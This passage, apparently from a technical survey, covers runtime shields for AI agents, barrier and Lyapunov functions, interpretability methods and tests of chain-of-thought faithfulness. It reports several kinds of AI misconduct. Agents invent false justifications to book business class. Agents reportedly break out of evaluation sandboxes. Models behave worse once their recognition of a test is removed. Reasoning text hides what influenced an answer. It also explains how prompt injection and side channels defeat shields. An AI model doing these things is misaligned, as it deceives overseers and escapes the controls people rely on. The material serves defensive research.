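This works because a stationary robot is usually safe. For a software agent, the simple controller might stop all activity and call an employee, but stopping halfway through a task can do harm. If the agent has taken money from one account and not yet credited the other, the simple controller has to complete or reverse the transfer before stopping.

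### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A physical system has continuous variables such as position and speed, so a program cannot list all its states. A barrier function can mark out the safe ones. For the robot, it could be

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the distance to a stationary obstacle, $v$ the speed and $a$ the braking rate. As long as $h$ is zero or more, the robot can stop in time. When it brakes fully, $d$ and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant. From every safe state there is thus an action that keeps the robot safe. A shield can leave the learned controller alone while $h$ is large and restrict it as $h$ approaches zero.

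One can prove that a system settles at a target by finding a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system moves. For example, if a controller halves a drone's distance $x$ from its target every second, then $V = x^2$ falls to a quarter of its value each second, and the drone's distance from the target approaches zero.

For more complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as $h$ or $V$. Training adjusts the function only at sampled states, so a verifier then has to prove that the conditions hold at every state in a region.

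The systems in such proofs are still small. The cersyve control tasks in the 2026 verification competition have at most six state variables. Ladner and colleagues also include 80 problems about a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt and three for their rates of change. The network has only 275 parameters. The problems use a small neural network to approximate the equations of the drone's physics, so a proof covers the approximation and may not hold for an actual drone.

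A drone that moves in three dimensions has about 12 state variables. If a verifier divided the range of each variable into ten parts, it would have to check a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for 12. Real verifiers divide the space more efficiently, but the amount of computation still grows quickly with the number of variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which tests a faster branch-and-bound method on six systems, lists very high-dimensional systems as an unsolved problem. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports proofs for larger networks than SMT-based verifiers can handle. Larger networks can describe more complicated safe regions, but verifying them does not remove the limit on the number of state variables.

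### Rules for language model agents

A language model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this text to this address". A program can intercept these calls, even though a few numbers can't describe the agent's situation.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules about such calls. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For instance, a transfer of money to anyone outside the user's family might trigger a request for confirmation. Other possible responses are to stop, carry out a predefined action or make the model reconsider. Wang and colleagues report that the checks take milliseconds.

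They first wrote the rules by hand and tested them on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Because they based the rules on the test's own descriptions of the risks, the result does not show how the rules would handle a hazard that nobody had described.

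A test on 750 risky programming requests gives a better idea of false alarms. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs did not contain the requested flaw. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, or 17%, to be false alarms. All 58 came from four categories, including system monitoring, and every flag in those four categories was false.

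OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote less effective rules. On hazards the model had not seen, its rules caught 71% of the robot's dangerous tasks, and about 4% of their alarms were false. The rules also caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

AgentSpec's rules usually check one action at a time, which an attacker can exploit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction hidden in an email can lead an agent to make a series of calls that each look harmless but together do harm. For example, reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but not when the email contains the file. To catch this, a monitor must record earlier calls and track where each piece of data came from. According to the paper, which applies temporal logic to two security benchmarks, rules that depend on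 earlier calls require reliable records of the data's origin.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a shield that uses the full construction described above, with temporal logic, an automaton and a game against the environment. It starts from an ordinary staff manual, such as a company's rules for business travel. One language model translates the manual into formal rules, another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not, and a third resolves disagreements between the labels and the rules. An SMT solver checks details such as the class of a ticket. When the shield blocks a call, it also suggests a permitted next step, because agents otherwise tend to repeat the blocked call.

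Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in line with the manual in all five attempts. On airline tasks, the shield raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, it rose from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 23% to 26% for Haiku. The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so Haiku's gains may be due to chance. An attempt fails if the agent breaks a rule or leaves the work unfinished, so the results don't show what share of forbidden calls the shield stopped or what share of acceptable calls it blocked.

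Translating each manual is a one-time expense, and the team used a subscription that cost 100 dollars a month. During each task, another language model converts the user's request and some tool results into facts that the rules can refer to. With GPT-4.1, this cost between 0.3 and 1.2 cents per task.

Other systems also have models draft the rules. ShieldAgent (2025) extracts them from policy documents. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), VeriGuard (2025) generates a safety policy, formally verifies it before the agent starts and uses it to monitor the agent's actions.

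### When a shield fails

The guarantee depends on the rule, the model of the environment and the enforcement point, where the shield intercepts actions. Even the bank's short formula is faulty, because the automaton stays in "approved" after an employee approves one letter, and the agent can then send anything to anyone. The rule should read $\neg\,\mathit{send}(m)\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{approve}(m)$ for every message $m$. MENTOR similarly ties each distance check to one travel route. If $m$ is only a file name, the agent could still change the text after approval, so the identifier has to depend on the content.

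MENTOR finds such faults by testing, which Anand and colleagues say does not prove that the rules capture the manual. Koomullil's file pilot had the same weakness, since its rules allowed the unsafe actions that got through. Some requirements also cannot be written in the logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a common form of temporal logic can express "an alarm follows within ten steps" but not a limit on the rate of false alarms, which requires counting.

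A correct rule can also be applied to false facts. In tests without a shield, agents often tried to book business class after inventing an urgent reason. MENTOR looks for the reason in the user's request and ignores the agent's claim, but it relies on a language model to read the request correctly.

The model of the environment can be wrong too. If the water tank's inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, once the environment behaves in a way the model excludes, this counts as a win for the shield, which would then allow every action. A careful engineer would make the shield stop the system or raise an alarm instead. In the bank's case, if a colleague's mailbox forwarded everything to a private account, the internal email in the table's first row would leave the bank without approval.

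Finally, every action must pass through the shield. An agent that can run programs could write one that contacts an outside server directly, without using the email tool. AgentSpec searches the code for suspicious commands to catch such cases, but code can do the same thing in many other ways.

Security engineers have used the "reference monitor" for this problem since the 1970s. It must check every access, withstand tampering and be small enough to verify. *VIGIL* (2026) applies the idea to agents by checking each call against rules about the whole run. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in August. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

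A shield that checks only approved tools gives no protection once an agent finds another way to reach the network. Protection is stronger if only the shield has the mail password and all outside network access, because the agent then cannot send anything without going through the shield. This still assumes that the barrier between the agent and the network has no gaps.

### Control over a system that nobody understands

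A shield can help meet both of ISO/IEC's conditions for controllability without explaining why the agent chooses its actions. The first condition is that the controller has enough information about the system's state. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield in the video game Seaquest, treating the neural network that steered the submarine as a black box. The shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the simulator. It enforced two rules about when to surface, and it did not lower the score. A shield for the bank's rule needs only the approval, the mail queue and the proposed action.

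The second condition is that the system carries out the controller's instructions. A shield can block an action whether or not the agent cooperates, but MENTOR's written advice helps only if the agent follows it. Llama 3.1, a small model, sometimes didn't. For models whose token probabilities are accessible, Anand and colleagues therefore set to zero the probability of tokens that lead only to forbidden calls and raised the probability of useful ones. This increased Llama's success rate from 5–20% to 30–60%. They still checked each finished call, because details that are permitted individually can be forbidden in combination.

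The shield's log can record the proposed action, the state at the time and the rule that blocked it. A bank employee could learn from it that the agent tried to schedule a letter without approval, but not why. Blocking an action does not change the agent's parameters, so the agent may propose the same action again. Alshiekh and colleagues penalised a learning agent for each unsafe choice but could not guarantee that it would stop making them by the end of training, so the shield has to stay in place afterwards.

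## Causal models of a network's internal computation

A shield's log can record that an agent tried to send a letter too early, but the reason for the attempt lies in the network's computation. Researchers can study this computation by experiment because a neural network has the form of a structural causal model. The variables are activations, the numbers that neurons output for a given input, and the equations are the operations that compute each activation from earlier ones.

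Experiments are much easier to run on a network than in most other causal research. Nobody can move a bank's applicants to other postcodes while leaving their wealth and debt unchanged, so an economist has to estimate the effect of a postcode from data and assumptions. An engineer with a copy of a network knows every equation, can set any activation to any value, and can repeat the run with everything else unchanged. The difficulty is that even a small language model computes many thousands of activations for each token, and usually no single one corresponds to a familiar variable such as a postcode or a debt ratio.

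### Activation patching

The basic experiment, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the network into another run whose input differs in one respect. One much-studied input is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". In the second input, Mary gives the apple, so the right answer is "John".

The researcher runs the second version and saves its activations. She then runs the first version, overwrites one or more activations with the saved values, and lets the network compute the rest. If the answer changes from "Mary" to "John", the overwritten part carries information that the answer depends on. By repeating this at every layer and every word, she can find where the network holds that information at each stage.

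*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, notes that values taken from a second input are ones the network produces for some text, while an arbitrary number could put it in a state that never occurs in use. Some of that risk remains, because the patched value may never occur together with the rest of the first run.

Patching one component at a time can miss components that work together, and networks sometimes compensate for a part that a researcher disables. Many researchers therefore look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that is enough to perform the task. Mueller and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness as

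$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the scores of the two candidate answers before softmax. $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit disabled, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component disabled. If the difference is 4 for the full network, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything disabled, then $f$ is 0.75.

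They compute $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and derive two scores from the resulting curve. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the full network. A circuit can do well on the first score and badly on the second. With $f = 1.2$, for example, it performs better than the full network, perhaps because it leaves out a component that favours the wrong answer. The departure from the full network matters more for tracing a decision, because an account of why a bank's model refused an applicant should include whatever counted in her favour.

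### Causal abstraction

Patching shows where information is, but not what the network computes with it. Causal abstraction tests a specific hypothesis about that computation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory. The researcher writes down a small causal model, assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether matching interventions on the model and the network have the same effect. The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the causal model is used to predict the effect of the patch.

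Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The researcher picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the small model, $S$ is 9 for the source, and putting this value into the base run gives $9 + 3 = 12$ instead of 6. She then copies the activation she has assigned to $S$ from the network's source run into its base run. If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis passes this test. An output of 6 would mean the activation has no effect on the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest it already contains the sum of all three numbers.

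One such success is weak evidence, because the swap would also give 12 if the network first computed $b + c$ (as $1 + 11$) or $a + c$ (as $10 + 2$). All three hypotheses predict 12 because each source number is 3 larger than its base number, so replacing any two of them adds 6. With the source (4, 6, 9), the predictions are 13 for $a + b$, 16 for $b + c$ and 15 for $a + c$. The test pairs therefore need to include some for which the hypotheses predict different outputs.

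Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network and the small model give the same output after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs with matching outputs after the swap}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

If the outputs match for 870 of 1,000 pairs, the IIA is 87%. Few hypotheses about large networks reach 100%, so research on them aims for approximate abstraction, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The score needs a baseline because a useless hypothesis can reach about 50% on a task with two possible answers.

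Agreement between the models also does not determine where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes for exact abstraction. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires a separate block of the network for each variable. In the example, one block would have to contain $S$ and another $c$, so that a researcher could change either without changing the other.

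### Distributed alignment search

Networks rarely store a variable in neurons that encode nothing else. Suppose the adding network has two neurons, $n_1 = S + c$ and $n_2 = S - c$, and outputs $n_1$. The base (1, 2, 3) gives $n_1 = 6$ and $n_2 = 0$, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives $n_1 = 15$ and $n_2 = 3$. Swapping in the source's $S$ alone should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. But swapping $n_1$ gives 15 and swapping $n_2$ leaves the output at 6, even though the network contains $S$ as $(n_1 + n_2)/2$.

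The researcher can solve this by changing the coordinates. The sum $n_1 + n_2$ is always $2S$, and the difference $n_1 - n_2$ is always $2c$. If she takes the sum from the source (18) and the difference from the base (6), solving for the neurons gives $n_1 = 12$ and $n_2 = 6$. The network then outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. She has rotated the axes by 45 degrees and replaced one of the new coordinates with its source value.

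In a real layer with thousands of neurons, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for the variable, and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. A program then adjusts the rotation until swaps in the chosen dimensions produce the outputs that the small model predicts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes this as replacing a "localist" search over individual neurons. The researcher measures the IIA on pairs not used in training.

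Mueller and colleagues compared methods of locating variables in four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, and DAS performed best. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS to study how Llama handles cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year, and concludes that the model relies on ordinary base-10 addition. This conclusion is more informative than a patching result because it specifies a procedure, which researchers can use to predict the effect of changing an intermediate value.

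### Sutter and colleagues' objection

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map between the network and the small model to be a simple function such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

The theorem also requires that the possible inputs be countable, as texts are. In every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and each possible answer must have a pattern of activations that produces it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions hold at least approximately for common networks.

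The adding network gives a rough idea of why the theorem is true. Suppose the network never computes $S$. Its activations for (1, 2, 3) still differ from those for every other input, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and attach the labels $S = 3$ and $c = 3$. When the researcher changes the first label to 9, the map only needs to return some pattern of activations that makes the network output 12, and the conditions guarantee that one exists. The test therefore succeeds even though only the map computes $S$.

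This can also happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task with Mary and John. With this map, untrained models with random parameters reached an IIA of 100%. Two of the models could not do the task even after full training, but the map still aligned them with the algorithm. On a smaller network that compares pairs of objects, the most complex map reached over 80% before the network was trained.

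Complex maps also eliminated a difference between layers. In the trained comparison network, rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in the early layers. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

A map that exists in theory can still be hard to find. One algorithm for the comparison task, which starts by copying the first object, stayed at about 50% with every map the researchers tried. They suspect their non-linear map was too small for it.

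### Limits on the map and tests on new cases

One response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Some evidence supports this restriction. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout. But Sutter and colleagues found no principle from which to derive the restriction, and small recurrent networks are known to store some information non-linearly. If a large model does the same, a linear search will miss that information.

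Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They argue that even a complicated map gives control in principle, because it specifies how to change the network so that it behaves as the algorithm would. But a good explanation, they say, should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and such a map may not. They give the analogy of a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match. If she uses a general idea of sameness, she should also be able to tell whether two arrows match when each points up or down. An account that covers only shapes and faces would not support that prediction.

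In one such test, Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and the IIA was low. Mueller and colleagues took the same precaution in their benchmark, whose hidden test for this task contains names and objects absent from the public data. Success on new cases is also useful evidence in a map's favour. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a question, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

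*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network into what looks like a single variable. Its example is a grammar rule that no competent language model follows, in which "man" takes a singular verb ("the man is") and "woman" takes a plural one ("the woman are").

Suppose that one neuron $g$ is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman and has no effect on the verb. Another neuron $v$ is −1 for both, and the network writes a plural verb when $v$ is positive. The researcher uses the coordinates $g + v$ and $g - v$, which again amount to a rotation. They are −4 and −2 for the man, and 2 and 4 for the woman. If the researcher puts the woman's first coordinate into the man's run, the coordinates become 2 and −2, which corresponds to $g = 0$ and $v = 2$. The network now writes "the man are". The swap makes it look as if the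 subject's gender determined the verb, although the network has no connection from one to the other.

Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, and that a rotation is enough under stricter conditions. They found one for the absurd rule in Pythia-1B, a model that has learned the real rules of agreement.

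A more worrying case involves a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously about how a network adds two-digit numbers. To add 27 and 64, it might compute the sum of the tens digits (8), the last digit of the sum of the ones digits (1) and whether to carry. If so, swapping in "no carry" from the sum 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of such sums correctly, but Mueller and colleagues could not locate the carry variable with a rotation. The swaps worked much better when Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two dimensions.

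Removing those two dimensions, to test whether the model uses them, lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model may have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence against the supposed carry variable but not proof. A map of the two dimensions gave further evidence against it, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, the two directions overlapped.

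A high IIA is therefore necessary for a linear account but not sufficient. A careful study would also test new kinds of input and remove the supposed variable to see whether performance drops. The carry experiment also shows that an intervention can control a model's output without explaining how the model computes it. Changing the parasite feature can alter the tens digit predictably, even though the model apparently does not use that feature to add.

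### Editing a stored fact

In an earlier, opposite case, a causal account seemed informative but did not help with control. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations at one place at a time and measured how much the probability of "Paris" recovered. If the probability is 90% without noise, 5% with noise and 60% after restoring one layer, that layer seems important for recalling the fact.

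Researchers then changed the parameters at that place to make the model give a different city. This often worked, and in many papers they treated it as confirmation that they had found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that a successful edit does not show whether editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger, or whether an edit elsewhere would also work, or work better. They compared edits across layers and found that causal tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit.

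The bank's formula shows how this can happen. A correct causal analysis identifies the postcode term, $-0.5p$, but an engineer could cancel its effect at a later step by changing the approval rule from $s \geq 0$ to $s \geq -0.5p$. The best place to make a change depends on what else it affects, and a trace of one decision contains little information about that. The experiments were done in 2023 on models that are now old, but the logical point that a successful edit does not validate a causal account also applies to newer models.

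### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Many interventions leave the parameters alone and change the activations during each run, a technique known as steering. To make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, a developer can collect texts with and without that topic, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction $w$. During a run, the program replaces each activation vector $h$ in the chosen layer with

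$$h + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds such directions without labelled texts. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. A language model then describes each entry based on the texts that activate it. Developers hoped to get a list of a model's concepts, each of which they could control separately.

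*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods against ordinary ones on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the models answered ten everyday instructions, five used to choose the strength and five to calculate the final score. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

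The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores, which penalises side effects. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5$. If the steering is so strong that the model writes about the bridge instead of following the instruction, relevance is 0 and so is the overall score.

| Method | What the developer changes | Result for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions in the text | Best |
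| Fine-tuning | The parameters, or small added modules, by further training | Second |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a direction trained on labelled examples | Competitive with both |
| Difference of averages | Activations, along $w$ | Behind ReFT-r1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along a dictionary entry | Behind both of the other activation methods |

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 themselves and trained it on at most 144 examples per concept. Its good result suggests that intervening on activations can be useful if the developer has labelled examples of the desired behaviour. Detecting a concept is closer to tracing than to control. The difference of averages was among the best methods for detection, and SAEs again performed worse.

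Mueller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about SAEs with a different test, in which SAE entries were no better than individual neurons for locating the variables of a small causal model. On both benchmarks, then, methods that train on the specific variable or concept scored better than a general dictionary. But training on a specific target also makes parasite features possible, so a better score does not guarantee a better explanation.

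A 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs?*, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It applies AxBench's ratings to Gemma-2-9B with labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Wu and colleagues had taken their concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE entries. An entry with a wrong description may get a low score even if it reliably steers the model towards something other than the stated concept. The ranking of SAEs may therefore depend a good deal on how the developer chooses and labels the entries.

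Prompting may also have an advantage in AxBench that it would lose elsewhere, because a model that follows instructions will readily mention a bridge when asked to. Developers concerned with safety need control when a user's prompt is designed to override theirs, or when the model does not follow the instruction. Wu and colleagues mention such attacks as a weakness of prompting and fine-tuning, but their main test does not include an attacker. They also cite a 2024 result in which SAEs offered the best available compromise between preventing a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) and preserving its other abilities. Unlike prompting, steering requires access to the activations, which companies that sell a model over the internet usually do not share.

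### Removing signs that a model recognises a test

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported interventions on much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for activations that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so in its answer or its written reasoning. For each layer $\ell$, they compute how a small change in the activations there would affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 texts:

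$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and then converting the result to token scores in the model's usual way gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce at some point. The average separates a general tendency to say a word from the way the model happens to use the activation in one text. Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the activation patterns that combine a few of these directions.

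When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Sonnet 4.5 counted to five. In the middle layers, the list contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In some safety evaluations, the list contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed these representations from the activations while the model ran. In some cases, the model showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. This matters for the sampling bounds discussed earlier, which assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A developer can run an evaluation with and without the intervention to learn whether the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test. The comparison needs a control in which the developer removes unrelated representations of similar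 size, because almost any damage to a network can change its behaviour.

Another of their interventions swaps two concepts. Suppose an activation vector has a value of 5 along the direction for "France" and 1 along the direction for "Japan". The program swaps the two values and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. If the model's reasoning uses these directions, its answers should then change to Tokyo for the capital and the yen for the currency. According to Anthropic's post on the research, the model does use a single representation of "France" to recall the country's capital, currency and continent. That makes it less likely to be a parasite feature than a representation fitted to a single task.

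When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but had trouble with more complex reasoning. They also used their account of the computation to develop a method of control. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, without training its behaviour in the uninterrupted task. Its behaviour in that task improved too. Most of the improvement vanished when they removed the new representations, which supports the explanation that the training worked through them.

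### The unexplained remainder

The J-space covers a small part of what the model computes. According to Gurnee and colleagues, most of the features the model represents lie outside it, and Anthropic adds that the model can use correct grammar and recall simple facts without it. In roughly the first third of the layers, the word lists are mostly noise. The basic method also misses concepts that take more than one token to express, although an extension can handle some of these. So an empty list is not evidence that a model lacks hidden intentions.

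Accounts based on causal abstraction are more exact but narrower. They typically describe one or two variables in one task, and the score does not measure what the network does with the same activations in other tasks. Even within a task, researchers have to decide how to treat what the account leaves out. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.75, a quarter of the effect comes from components outside it, and these may matter most in unusual cases. Gross and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their compact proofs, even in very small models.

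Two-digit addition shows how limited these methods still are. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model by 2026 standards, the task has fewer than 10,000 possible questions, and schoolchildren learn an algorithm for it. Yet the carry variable that researchers eventually found in the model appears not to be a real representation of the carry. As Sutter and colleagues note, the model might still represent the carry in a non-linear form, but a search with non-linear maps could find a carry variable even in a network that had learned nothing.

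## Tracing answers and failures through reasoning text and action logs

A language model's activations are hard to interpret even when it adds two-digit numbers, but anyone can read its chain of thought. If that text shows how the model reached its answer, it is a causal trace that takes almost no extra work to produce. In the loan officer test, however, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely mentioned an applicant's religion when religion had changed its decision, which is a reason to doubt that the text shows this. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. They cannot compare the text with that process directly, so they change the text or the question and see whether the answer changes.

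### Changing the reasoning text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changing a model's reasoning text changed its answer, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must calculate what share of the population owns at least four. It multiplied the two numbers and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning text and had the model continue from there, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the text.

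They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an immediate answer. The full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Written reasoning raised the model's algebra score from 28% to 43%, but the model scored 96% on the easiest science set with or without it. The model probably relied more on written reasoning when it could not do the task without it.

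If a model settles on an answer before writing its reasoning, the text did not cause the answer, though it may still describe the real reasons. A text that does affect the answer may leave out other influences. Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the text helped through something other than its stated content. Replacing it with dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording it made little difference, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words. These results come from a 2023 model, and in most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning text.

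*LIFT* (2025) expresses the truncation test as a score for each step $r_i$ in the reasoning, given a question $q$ and an answer $a$:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

If the answer has a probability of 90% after the full text and 30% when the text stops before step $i$, the score is $\ln(0.9/0.3)$, about 1.1. If the probability is already 88% at that point, the score is only about 0.02. The score measures the combined effect of step $i$ and everything after it, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single sentence.

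Resampling can do that better. A program returns to the point just before a sentence and has the model continue many times. It then compares the answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow a sentence of different meaning. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. Suppose the model answers "yes" 80% of the time after the original sentence and 50% of the time after other sentences. The sentence's importance is then

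$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied resampling to two small reasoning models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters. In both, sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty affected the answer more than sentences that performed a calculation or recalled a fact. The calculations may still have been necessary, because the model may redo a removed calculation a few lines later. *Thought Branches* therefore also estimates the effect of keeping a sentence's content out of the whole text.

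### Planting a hint

Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a note that an expert prefers answer C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training with rewards made models use hints more, they mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases.

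*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1, 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Training a model to reason thus seems to make it more likely to disclose what influenced its answers. The difference between 39% and 59% for the same model shows how much the result depends on the choice of hints and questions.

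Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of such cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. The model's family and training method predicted the acknowledgment rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and across all models it was only 35.5% for hints that encouraged the model to be consistent with an earlier answer.

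Measured acknowledgement rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the classifier.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models recognising the influence and suppressing it in the answer. But final answers are often short and omit most of the reasoning, and a keyword search may count texts that mention the hint only to dismiss it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of the evidence.

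*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without artificial, planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each differently. For example, it might agree that one river is longer than another, then agree with the reverse. The reasoning models in the study were more faithful than the others, but not completely.

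### Monitoring the reasoning

An operator may be able to catch misconduct without a complete account of the computation if the text usually reveals harmful plans. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a monitor, typically another language model, can infer from the available text what a model did.

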